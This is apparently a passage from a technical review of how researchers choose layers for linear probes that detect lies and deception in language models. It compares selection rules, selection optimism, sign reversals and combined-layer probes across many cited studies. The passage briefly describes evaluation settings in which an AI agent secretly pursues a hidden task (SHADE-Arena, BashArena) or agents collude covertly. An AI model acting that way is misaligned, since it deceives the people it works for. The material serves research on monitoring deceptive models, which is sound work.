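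The formula predicts an excess of about this size. For 800 examples, 12 layers and an accuracy of 0.80, it gives 0.023 with independent errors and 0.007 with a correlation of 0.9. Acharya and colleagues note that their procedure was not fully nested, because the probes used to choose the layer for one fold had been trained partly on that fold. The true optimism could therefore differ somewhat from these figures.

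They checked this because their main question was whether larger models hold more information about spelling. In preliminary runs they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidate layers and so more chances to score well by luck. Before the final analysis, they decided to restate the preliminary results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and increased with a model's depth. The optimism did not exceed 0.03 or increase with depth.

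Sadeghi and Becker provide the best evidence on truth detection. They decided in advance to use a layer at about 44% of each model's depth, and later compared it with the best of ten layers. Only the first of their three tasks, separating true from false TruthfulQA answers, is truth detection.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false answers | 0 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
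| Positive or negative reviews | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Questions the model can answer | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Each number is the AUROC at the best layer minus the AUROC at the preset one, so a zero means that the preset layer was the best. Besides selection optimism, these gaps include any real advantage of the best layer. For true and false answers, the standard error was about 0.004, so if errors were independent, luck alone could raise the highest AUROC among ten layers by about 0.006. We can't tell from these data whether Qwen's best layer is really better than the preset one, but a difference of 0.005 hardly matters.

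Sadeghi and Becker also chose the exact probe direction at each layer using the same data on which they reported results. As a check, they chose the direction using half of the data and tested it on the other half. The gap in score between the preset and best layers was still at most 0.006.

A third study, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probed 11 models on TruthfulQA and lists the best layer for each, at depths from 46% to 100%. It reports negligible bias from choosing the layer and the number of directions the probe uses, but the nested cross-validation it describes tested only the choice of the number of directions, from ten values. The nested result was 0.005 lower than ordinary cross-validation for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 higher for GPT-2-Large.

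This comparison doesn't measure how much selection inflates the score, even for the dimension, because the ordinary cross-validation used a fixed dimension of eight rather than the best-scoring one. The higher nested score for GPT-2-Large probably means that a smaller dimension suits that model better, which agrees with Cho and colleagues' other results. We don't know how much their choice of layer inflated the reported scores.

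### Choosing the layer on the lies being tested

The small figures above all come from choosing and testing on the same kind of data. The difference between layers can be far larger when a detector has to work on kinds of lie it was not built from. Al Zami and colleagues made one detector by having each model play 12 deceptive characters and 13 honest ones and taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They decided in advance to read the middle layer, which is layer 40 of 80 in Qwen2.5-72B. There the detector had these AUROCs:

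| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.539 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.187 |
| Lying when instructed to | 0.597 |
| Statements paired with honest or deceptive instructions | 0.744 |

Al Zami and colleagues summarise such results with a transfer score. Each dataset in turn is used for training and the other three for testing. If a detector's direction is fixed, the training data can only determine which end of it counts as lying. Training on any of three datasets leaves the direction as it is. Training on the denials reverses it, because the AUROC there is below 0.5, and the AUROCs on the other three datasets fall to 0.461, 0.403 and 0.256. The average over all 12 train-test pairs is 0.453, slightly worse than chance.

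They then tried 16 depths. In Qwen, the transfer score stayed near chance until 71% of the way through the model, then reached 0.852 at a later layer. They label this result post hoc because they found the layer only by looking at the test scores. The 0.852 may come from a second set of role-plays, in which Qwen stayed in character more often and the middle layer scored 0.469 rather than the 0.453 it scored in the first set. Either way, choosing the layer post hoc raised the score by almost 0.4 over the middle layer.

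Sampling luck can explain very little of this. At the middle layer, the 95% interval for the difference between this detector and a trained probe extended about 0.011 either way. With sampling error of that size, choosing the best of 16 independent layers would add about 0.01 to the score. If the researchers collected ten times as many examples of the same lies, the late layer would almost certainly score highest again.

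The question is whether it would also win on other lies. A more complete description of a layer's score on one kind of lie has three parts:

test score = average over kinds of lie + effect of this kind of lie + sampling noise

Testing on more examples reduces sampling noise, but reducing the error from variation between kinds of lie requires testing on more kinds. As an invented example, suppose that all layers are equally good on average, that a layer's AUROC varies between kinds of lie with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that this variation has a correlation of 0.5 between layers. A researcher who picks the best of 16 layers on one kind of lie will overestimate that layer's average AUROC across kinds by 0.10 × √0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.125, however many examples there are. Averaging over four unrelated kinds of lie would halve the error to about 0.06.

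Evidence from another model suggests that this variation is large. In Llama-3.3-70B, moving a probe from layer 20 to layer 40 fixed its reversal on denials of knowledge but made it reverse on insider trading. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports a similar trade-off for a probe on the same model. Moving that probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its score from 0.645 to 0.862 on one evaluation but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another. Choosing between these two layers by the first evaluation would therefore have led to the much lower score on the second.

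The score of 0.852 still shows that Qwen's late layers contain information that separates these lies from honest answers, and it is a reasonable estimate of how well the detector would work on the same kinds of lie. It does not show how well the detector would work on new kinds of lie, and Al Zami and colleagues did not test that layer on any.

Choosing a layer after seeing the test results can also distort a comparison between methods. At Qwen's late layer, the role-play detector and probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others performed about equally well. But at the middle layer the probes had a transfer score of 0.559, and comparing that with the role-play detector's 0.852 would make the detector look far better.

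Fixing the layer in advance prevents this kind of selection, but the preset layer can still be a lucky choice. In Gemma-3-27B, the same type of detector scored 0.921 at the preset layer (31 of 62), 0.425 three layers earlier, and 0.832 three layers later. It beat the trained probes by 0.175 at the preset layer, but was ahead at only seven of the 16 depths. The score may change so sharply partly because a drop in AUROC from 0.51 to 0.49 on one dataset reverses the detector's sign for all the others.

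### Choosing the sign, token and probe as well

Researchers usually choose other settings along with the layer. If they also try three token positions and three types of probe, they are choosing from 288 combinations instead of 32 layers. If the errors are independent, the largest error averages about 2.87 standard errors instead of 2.07, which raises the excess in the first example from 0.058 to 0.081.

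The new options may also be less correlated with each other than neighbouring layers are. If the correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the excess with 288 combinations is about 0.044, compared with 0.018 for the layers alone. An estimate based only on the number of layers can therefore be much too low.

The choice of token can affect the score more than the choice of layer. Al Zami and colleagues normally averaged the activations over the whole reply, but they also tried five other methods, such as using only the first or last token. This was the effect on the role-play detector's mean AUROC at the middle layer:

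| Model | Average over the reply | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.441 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The best method differed between models and was chosen by test score. In three models the gain was at most 0.011. In Qwen, using the first token gave a gain of 0.234, which is too large to attribute to sampling luck but may depend on the particular lies tested.

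Sadeghi and Becker also found that the choice of layer mattered less than the choice of tokens on TruthfulQA. Changing from the preset layer to the best one improved the AUROC by at most 0.005. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score, instead of using the last token, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. Part of this drop occurred because they had computed the direction from last tokens only but applied it to every token. Averaging the tokens and recomputing the direction lowered the AUROC by 0.016 or less.

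The choice of sign has the largest effect, because reversing a probe turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. The Qwen detector's four AUROCs in the earlier table average 0.517. Choosing the better sign for each dataset would turn the 0.187 on denials into 0.813 and raise the average to 0.673. The detector would be no better, because someone using it on a new reply would not know which sign to apply. Doing this at every layer would also hide every reversal, because no AUROC could fall below 0.5.

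Choosing a detector's sign on the test data raises its expected AUROC from 0.5 to 0.5 plus about 0.8 standard errors, even if its scores are unrelated to the labels. Cho and colleagues deliberately gave this advantage to an older method they compared with their own, choosing its sign on the full dataset, but it still scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

In a typical search over several options, Ying and colleagues first fixed the type of probe and the way of combining tokens, and kept the five best layers. At each of those layers they tried three types of probe with three ways of combining tokens, for 45 combinations, and they also tuned whether to rescale the activations. They judged each combination by its average AUROC across several kinds of truth, which makes it less likely that the winner suits only one kind. But the winner's average is still the highest of many, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

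The permutation test and nested cross-validation both correct for such searches if they include every choice. For the permutation test, the researcher has to repeat the search over layers, tokens, probe types and signs on each shuffled run. For nested cross-validation, the researcher has to make all of these choices on the inner folds, without using the outer test data. If a researcher picks the token position by its test score and then runs nested cross-validation over layers alone, the resulting score will still be too high.

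## How researchers choose the layer and where the rules fail

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a layer. Some take the layer with the best score on validation data, some test the probe on a second kind of lie, and others use a fixed depth. Published detectors for Llama-3.3-70B use layers from 18 to 44. Each rule can fail, usually because the data it is based on leave out the kind of statement or lie that the probe must later classify.

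### The best validation score

The simplest rule is to train a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the highest score on validation data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applies this rule to ten probes for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers held out part of each probe's training data and took the earliest layer that reached the top AUROC. This gave layers between 18 and 34 for eight probes, and layers 4 and 5 for the other two.

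Cross-validation on the training data works the same way but doesn't require setting examples aside permanently. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses it for a deception probe on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were 306 true facts, each used twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. The researchers chose layer 12.

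These scores are too close together to rank the layers. After setting aside a fifth of the facts for testing, the researchers had about 245 pairs, or 49 in each of five folds. If one honest example scores above all 49 deceptive ones in its fold, that fold's AUROC falls by 1/49, or 0.020, and the average over the five folds falls by 0.004. One misplaced example out of 490 could therefore explain the gap between 0.996 and 1.000.

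More validation data would help only a little, because AUROC stops rising once every deceptive example ranks above every honest one. Suppose the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. A layer where the centres are five standard deviations apart has an AUROC of 0.9998, and a layer where they are ten apart has an AUROC of 1.0000.

Even if researchers could rank the layers with a validation set, the ranking would apply only to the training task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for affirmative city facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, but that their results on negated facts were reversed up to layer 10. Choosing the earliest layer with a near-perfect score would therefore have meant choosing a probe that reversed on negated facts.

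The layer-12 deception probes had mixed results on new data. The best AUROC was 0.992 on a set of scenarios where, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies had the same wording and only the system prompt differed. On a second set, where the replies differed, the best AUROC was 0.706. The researchers tested only layer 12 on these sets, so we can't tell whether another layer would have done better. They think model size is a more likely cause of the lower score, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the second set with a 70B model.

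### Layers 4 and 5, and a separate role-play dataset

The two probes for which validation selected layers 4 and 5 come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The instruction probe is trained on true statements placed after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The self-description probe is the difference between the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

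Early layers can probably separate both kinds of training data by wording alone. Attention can carry information about the word "dishonest" to later tokens within a few layers, and "Yes" and "No" are different tokens from the start. That would explain why the validation scores peaked so early, but this is an inference.

The researchers replaced layers 4 and 5 with 22 and 36, the layers where these probes did best on role-play data from *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They then compared the early and later layers on five tests:

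- **Separate prompts:** The false replies come from a model playing a character such as a flat-earther, and the true ones from the same model as an ordinary assistant.
- **Shared prompt:** The replies are the same, but all of them follow the character's prompt.
- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
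- **Compliance:** The right answer breaks a formatting instruction, and the wrong answer follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Shared prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
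| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The instruction probe does better at layer 22 than at layer 4 on two tests and worse on three. Its drop on the likelihood test could be partly sampling noise, because that test has only 200 examples and the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.04. Sampling noise cannot explain the drop from 0.520 to 0.170 on the compliance test, which has 400 examples. At layer 22, the probe usually gives a higher truth score to a wrong answer in the right format than to a right answer in the wrong format. Using layer 4 does not solve this problem, since 0.520 is close to chance.

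The self-description probe does better at layer 36 on three tests, but on the persona belief test it ranks every pair in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would not fix the probe, because it would then rank most pairs in the wrong order on three tests instead of two. Its five scores at layer 36 would become 0.804, 0.345, 0.357, 1.000 and 0.044.

To choose a layer with role-play data, researchers need a second kind of labelled lie, which then becomes validation data and can no longer be used as a fair test. A layer chosen this way may also do poorly on other role-play. Layer 36 was the self-description probe's best layer on one role-play dataset, but its AUROC was 0.196 when the model played flat-earthers and similar characters. The dataset may also be too small to rank layers that perform similarly. A version used in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language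 Models* has only 54 replies, so the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.9.

### The ratio of between-class to within-class variance

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler chose their layer without training a probe at each one, and Bao and colleagues adopted the method. At every layer, they compared the distance between the true and false statements with the spread inside each group:

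R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (V_true + V_false)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the mean vectors of the true and false statements, μ is the mean of all statements, and V_true and V_false are the variances within the two groups. The best layer is the one with the highest R. R takes little computation and can exceed 1. It peaked at layer 12 (counting from 0) for Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 33 for Llama-3.1-70B.

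The ratio can also help avoid reversals if the data include negated statements. In the simplified model of negation, a is the strength of the general truth direction and b is the strength of the polarity-dependent one. If half of the statements are negated and the remaining variance in each group is 1, the ratio is a²/(b² + 1). A layer with a = 1 and b = 2 then has a ratio of 0.2, and a layer with a = 2 and b = 1 has a ratio of 2. With only affirmative statements, the ratio is a² + b², which is 5 at both layers.

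However, the layer where the ratio peaks depends on the data. When Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for nine tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the peak layer varied by task. Some models may have no clear peak. In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues found a clear peak for only one of six topics, sentences about Spanish words. They still tested probes at layer 12 of that model, though the ratio gave them little reason to expect that layer to work, and the probes failed on negated statements for every topic.

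The ratio can also be misleading because it includes variance in every direction, while a linear probe uses only one direction. Suppose the true and false means are at +1 and −1 along the truth direction at both layer A and layer B. At A, each group has a variance of 0.04 along that direction and a total of 99 along all others. At B, these variances are 1 and 9.9. The ratio is 0.010 at A and 0.092 at B, so the rule selects B. But a probe along the truth direction would have an AUROC of 1.000 at A and only 0.92 at B.

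Measurements by Poulis and colleagues suggest that a probe can work well at a layer where the truth direction accounts for little of the variance. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in the vectors for simple city facts but only 1% for one-operation sums, yet a probe could still separate true sums from false ones well.

### The layer with the largest causal effect

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find which activations affected the model's output, and trained their probes on those. A probe trained this way is less likely to depend on information that doesn't affect the output. To use this method, researchers need to change activations while the model runs, and they need a prompt whose answer depends on whether the statement is true.

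*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests whether the layers with the largest causal effect are also the best for detection. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B an honest conversation and asked whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. They then added the deception direction to the conversation's activations, one layer at a time, and measured this effect:

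effect = (D_steered − D_honest) / (D_deceptive − D_honest)

D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over conversations. If D is −0.6 for honest conversations and 0.4 for deceptive ones, and steering raises D for the honest ones to −0.1, the effect is 0.5. The researchers repeated this for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and for high-stakes situations. For each behaviour, they found the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

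| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |

The two methods agree on the layer for deception. For the other behaviours, choosing by causal effect would put the probe at least nine layers before the best detection layer. This may be because a change at an early layer can influence many later layers, while the information a probe needs may not be complete until later.

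The result may also depend on which effect researchers measure. Steering changed Llama's answers about whether someone else was being deceptive but had little effect on Llama's own replies. Another language model rated the deceptiveness of those replies from 1 to 10, and steering changed the average rating by at most 1.4 points on two test sets.

### The best average across domains

Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B by its average AUROC across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. This rule requires several labelled datasets, and the average covers only the domains in them. Probes trained on these five kinds of truth did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In most of their models, transfer between these truths and sycophantic lies peaked once in the middle layers and again in the late ones, so including sycophancy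 in the average might have led to a different layer.

But the training data were probably a bigger problem than the layer. A probe trained on all the domains, including sycophancy, detected sycophantic lies well at layer 33.

A high average can also hide a reversal on one dataset. This happened with insider trading when Al Zami and colleagues moved to layer 40 of the same model.

### A fixed fraction of depth

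The easiest rule is to choose a layer in advance, such as the middle one, which requires no validation data. Sadeghi and Becker's preset layer performed almost as well as the best layer on every task.

The best depth varies, however. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the best detection layers in one model were at 37.5% of the model's depth for deception, 59% for sycophancy and 62.5% for high-stakes situations. McKenzie and colleagues had used the same high-stakes training data with a 70B model and chosen layer 31 of 80, or 39%. They ranked layers by accuracy instead of AUROC, which could explain some of the difference.

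These figures don't show how much performance would drop at a fixed depth. Two layer profiles can peak far apart and still be nearly flat between the peaks, so that one preset layer would work for both.

### Layers used on Llama-3.3-70B

The table combines the layer choices for the ten probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* with those of other researchers. That study counts layers from 0, so some layer numbers may be off by one between papers.

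| Detector | Layer | Depth | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false facts | 18 | 23% | Validation score |
| True and false facts in a chat | 20 | 25% | Validation score |
| Facts in a chat, plus orders to answer wrongly | 20 | 25% | Validation score |
| Liars' Bench probe | 20 | 25% | Benchmark's setting |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 21 | 26% | Validation score |
| Instruction probe, logistic regression | 22 | 28% | Role-play data (validation gave 4) |
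| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 31 | 39% | Validation score |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 32 | 40% | Validation score |
| Ying and colleagues | 33 | 41% | Average across domains |
| Instruction probe, principal components | 34 | 43% | Validation score |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 34 | 43% | Validation score |
| Self-description probe | 36 | 45% | Role-play data (validation gave 5) |
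| Al Zami and colleagues | 20, 40, 44 | 25%, 50%, 55% | Comparison of several layers |

Published detectors use different layers, which makes it hard to tell why one beats another. For example, the two instruction probes learn from almost the same data, but one uses logistic regression and the other uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most. On the shared-prompt test, the logistic regression probe scored an AUROC of 0.438 and the principal components probe scored 0.824. This gap could come from the method or from the layers, which are 12 apart. Testing both probes at layers 22 and 34 would distinguish the effect of the method from that of the layer.

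Using one layer for every detector would remove that difference but put detectors that work best at other layers at a disadvantage. A detector that works best at layer 34 could do worse than another in a comparison at layer 20, even if it were the better detector when each used its own best layer.

### Evidence that the layer matters less than the training data

In some comparisons on this model, the layer is the same and the training data still make a large difference. At layer 20, the probe trained on facts in a chat had an AUROC of 0.105 on the compliance test. The researchers then added training questions where the system prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so that answering correctly meant disobeying. The new probe, also at layer 20, had an AUROC of 1.000. Its training data also included one extra topic, but a version trained without that topic did equally well.

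Changing the layer would probably not have fixed the original problem. Eight of the nine older probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on compliance, at layers from 18 to 34. The ninth, the self-description probe, scored 0.956 but failed on other tests.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also found that the choice of layer often matters little in a related task, detecting harmful requests. It tested detectors at every layer of 12 models. In three model families, AUROC varied little across layers, so the chosen layer scored about the same as its neighbours. The exception was Qwen2.5, where detectors that score activations along a direction, as truth probes do, failed in a band of layers. Choosing the layer by validation score avoided that band. In the instruction-tuned model, this method selected layer 22, where the AUROC was 0.975.

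Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, compared the effect of the layer with that of other choices. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, using facts that followed an honest or a deceptive instruction. They varied the wording of the two instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

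| Choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% of the variance and the layer 5.8%. If the AUROCs of all the probes had a standard deviation of 0.10, a share of 2.7% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.016 between layers, and a share of 70.6% to about 0.084 between instruction pairs.

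The instructions have a large effect even at a single layer. On a dataset where models lie about known facts under pressure, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374 at layer 20. Instructions about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked this pair of instructions by its test score, so 0.697 may be slightly too high. But when they repeatedly chose a pair using only half the data, they got the same one nine times out of ten.

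The choice of layer explained only a small share of the variance, partly because the range of layers was narrow. On Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, all roughly in the third quarter of the model. They wrote 57 instruction pairs, seven of them controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. A choice explains more variance when its options differ more, so including early layers could have increased the layer's share. If any of the 2,000 probes used control pairs, those pairs would have increased the share explained by the instructions.

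The analysis also could not have detected an interaction between the layer and the type of lie, because the type of lie was not one of the factors. Suppose a probe at layer 20 scores 0.9 on one type of lie and 0.5 on another, while a probe at layer 31 scores 0.5 and 0.9. Both average 0.7, so the layer would explain none of the variance in the averages, even though it determines which lies the probe detects. If the researchers instead entered a separate score for each type of lie, the interaction would be part of the unexplained 23.6%.

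The choice of validation data makes such an interaction even harder to see. Natarajan and colleagues used three kinds of lie: lies in fictional scenarios, attempts to convince a user of something false, and lies told on instruction. Al Zami and colleagues found that the layer made little difference for the last two kinds. It made a large difference for denials of hazardous knowledge or insider trading, which the validation data did not include. Natarajan and colleagues could test for the interaction by scoring every probe separately on each of their ten labelled datasets and trying a wider range of layers.

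## Whether combining layers removes the problem

A detector can use several layers at once, which avoids having to pick the best one. In most published comparisons, this gives about the same accuracy as the best single layer. Large probes that process all the layers together have sometimes done much better than averaging across layers. But combining layers doesn't prevent reversals, because a training set that teaches a probe the wrong feature at one layer can do the same at many others.

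### Averaging the layers' scores

The simplest method is to train a separate probe at each layer and average the results. Zou and colleagues used an early version in 2023, averaging a probe's score across layers to get a lie score for each token. With K logistic regression probes, the average probability that statement x is true is

p(x) = (1/K) × [σ(s₁(x)) + σ(s₂(x)) + … + σ(s_K(x))]

Here s₁(x) is the first probe's score for the statement, and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability.

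One reversed layer can outweigh a correct majority if its probe is confident enough. Suppose five probes give these probabilities for a true statement:

| Layer | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Four of the five probes are right, but the average probability is 0.492, so the detector labels the statement false. Averaging the raw scores first would be worse, because the last probe's score is −4.6 and the others are between 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is −0.55, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. A majority vote would get this statement right, but it treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99, which discards useful information when no layer is reversed.

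### Training one probe on several layers

A joint probe takes the vectors from all K layers as one long input:

score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_K·h_K + b

Training a single probe on several layers sets all its weights together, so the probe can give an unhelpful layer little weight or use the difference between two layers. But it has more weights to fit, for example 24,576 for six layers of 4,096 numbers each.

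*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) feeds the layers' vectors in order into a small transformer. The transformer attends across layers much as a language model attends across words, so the weight on each layer can vary from one reply to the next.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, selected a few locations instead. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and tested these probes on 41 validation datasets. For each dataset they kept the few heads whose probes performed best, then trained a final probe on all the selected heads together. Keeping one or two heads per dataset usually worked best.

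The final probes were about 70% accurate on eight datasets whose task types were not in the training data, compared with 51% to 54% for probes trained only on TruthfulQA. Most of this gain probably came from the more varied training data, since accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks.

### Combined probes and the best single layer

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) make the closest comparison in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They trained probes to separate correct answers from false or unsupported ones, using three datasets and three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation on the training data, trains probes at the best five and averages their probabilities. The table gives the mean AUROC over the nine model-dataset pairs.

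| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the five selected layers | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen after seeing the results | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Joint probe of Suresh and colleagues | 0.928 |

Averaging the selected layers beat the best single layer in all nine cases, but never by more than 0.009. LayerMix's main advantage is that it doesn't need test results to choose its layers. Its gain over the middle layer was only 0.013, but Lee and colleagues estimate that this would reduce false alarms by 15% to 20% at a threshold that catches 90% of the false answers. However, they trained and tested on the same kind of data, so we can learn little from their results about reversals on new kinds of lie.

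The small gain over the best layer is consistent with an earlier paper, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), which found no evidence that probes at different layers detected different types of hallucination.

### The training-loss rule in Telling FIBS

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested combined probes on much larger models. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply contained a statement the model should know is false. Two of their detectors average the results of separate probes at six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. One uses linear probes and the other small neural networks.

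Both keep a layer only if its probe's training loss is below 0.6. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gives the correct label. A probe that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.55, so the rule excludes only layers where the probe has barely learned anything. The rule doesn't use evaluation data, so it adds no selection optimism. But it also had no effect on the final detectors, because the highest loss at any layer was 0.51 and all six layers were kept.

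Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained two joint probes on the same six layers. They tested all four detectors on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task and in half of the runs also works on a hidden one. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's output for the answers "Yes" and "No". BashArena is a similar test with longer runs. These are the AUROCs for one large model, Kimi K3, with the BashArena figures covering three wordings of the question:

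| Detector | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear probes | 0.89 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Average of small neural networks | 0.94 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Joint probes | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |

On the other larger models, the four detectors were within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena.

The joint probes' advantage on Kimi K3 may come from their larger input and size rather than from how they combine layers. They read all the tokens in the final user and assistant turns, while the averaged probes read only one token. They also have 5.5 million and 8.1 million weights, compared with about 43,000 for the six linear probes together. These differences could also explain why both joint probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.998 on validation data, while the individual single-layer linear probes averaged 0.923.

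Joint probes did well here but worse than averaging in the tests by Lee and colleagues, possibly because the datasets in those tests had only about 4,000 to 20,000 examples. A probe with millions of weights needs many examples to learn which differences between layers matter.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) provides weaker evidence that combining layers helps. It averages linear probes from layers 26 to 30 to detect AI agents that secretly cooperate. On unfamiliar kinds of collusion, this combined detector's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across four models, while small neural networks that each used one of these layers averaged 0.56 to 0.77. The combined detector did better in every model, but this may be because it used linear probes rather than because it combined layers.

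### Three tests on a small model

Vicidomini found little benefit from combining layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three tests compared a classifier that used information from every layer with one that used only layer 16, the best single layer.

| Information used at each layer | Statements | AUROC, all layers | AUROC, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along one fixed truth direction, compressed to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 45 pairs of common facts | 0.923 | 0.938 |
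| Uncompressed position and a measure of its size | Harder pairs | 0.642 | 0.627 |
| Output of that layer's own probe | Harder pairs | 0.646 | 0.627 |

The first test looked for a truth signal spread across layers. The second avoided compression, which might have hidden growing uncertainty about false statements, but the size measure grew by nearly the same amount for true statements (2.83 to 5.91) as for false ones (2.65 to 5.86). The third tested whether different groups of layers have different functions, but accuracy rose smoothly to a single peak, with no sign of separate stages.

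All three differences are small enough to be noise. The standard error of each AUROC is about 0.027 for the 45 pairs, and would be about 0.025 for 250 harder pairs, the default in Vicidomini's code. Each combined classifier beat chance (p = 0.0099 against shuffled labels), but this test did not compare it with layer 16.

These tests used very little of the information in each layer. On 250 pairs from two harder sources, an ordinary linear probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.638 for Vicidomini's single direction. In this model, using more of one layer's vector helped far more than adding other layers.

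### Why agreement between neighbouring layers is weak evidence

Because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, their probes make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of K probes each have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If five probes have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, averaging their outputs reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45σ, a drop of more than half. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 0.96σ, a drop of 4%.

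When several probes agree on a statement, the strength of that evidence depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of five probes is right 80% of the time and that true and false statements are equally common. If the probes' errors were independent, five "true" verdicts would mean odds of 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, that the statement is true. If the probes always made the same mistakes, the odds would be 4 to 1, as with one probe.

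Some researchers require a result to hold at several consecutive layers. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested such rules for finding the first layer at which a probe does better than chance, using probes that locate binding pockets in proteins. In simulated data with 65 layers and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, they added a weak signal starting at layer 20. A rule requiring three consecutive layers above the chance threshold placed the start at layer 1, while requiring five correctly placed it at layer 20. When the noise was independent across layers, the three-layer rule gave layer 22.

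They then tested the rules on a real protein model with 48 layers. They shuffled the labels 100 times, so any detection was false, and used the same shuffle at every layer. The last column shows what would happen if each layer had an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold.

| Consecutive layers required | False detections measured | False detections if layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
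| 1 | about 70% | 91% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

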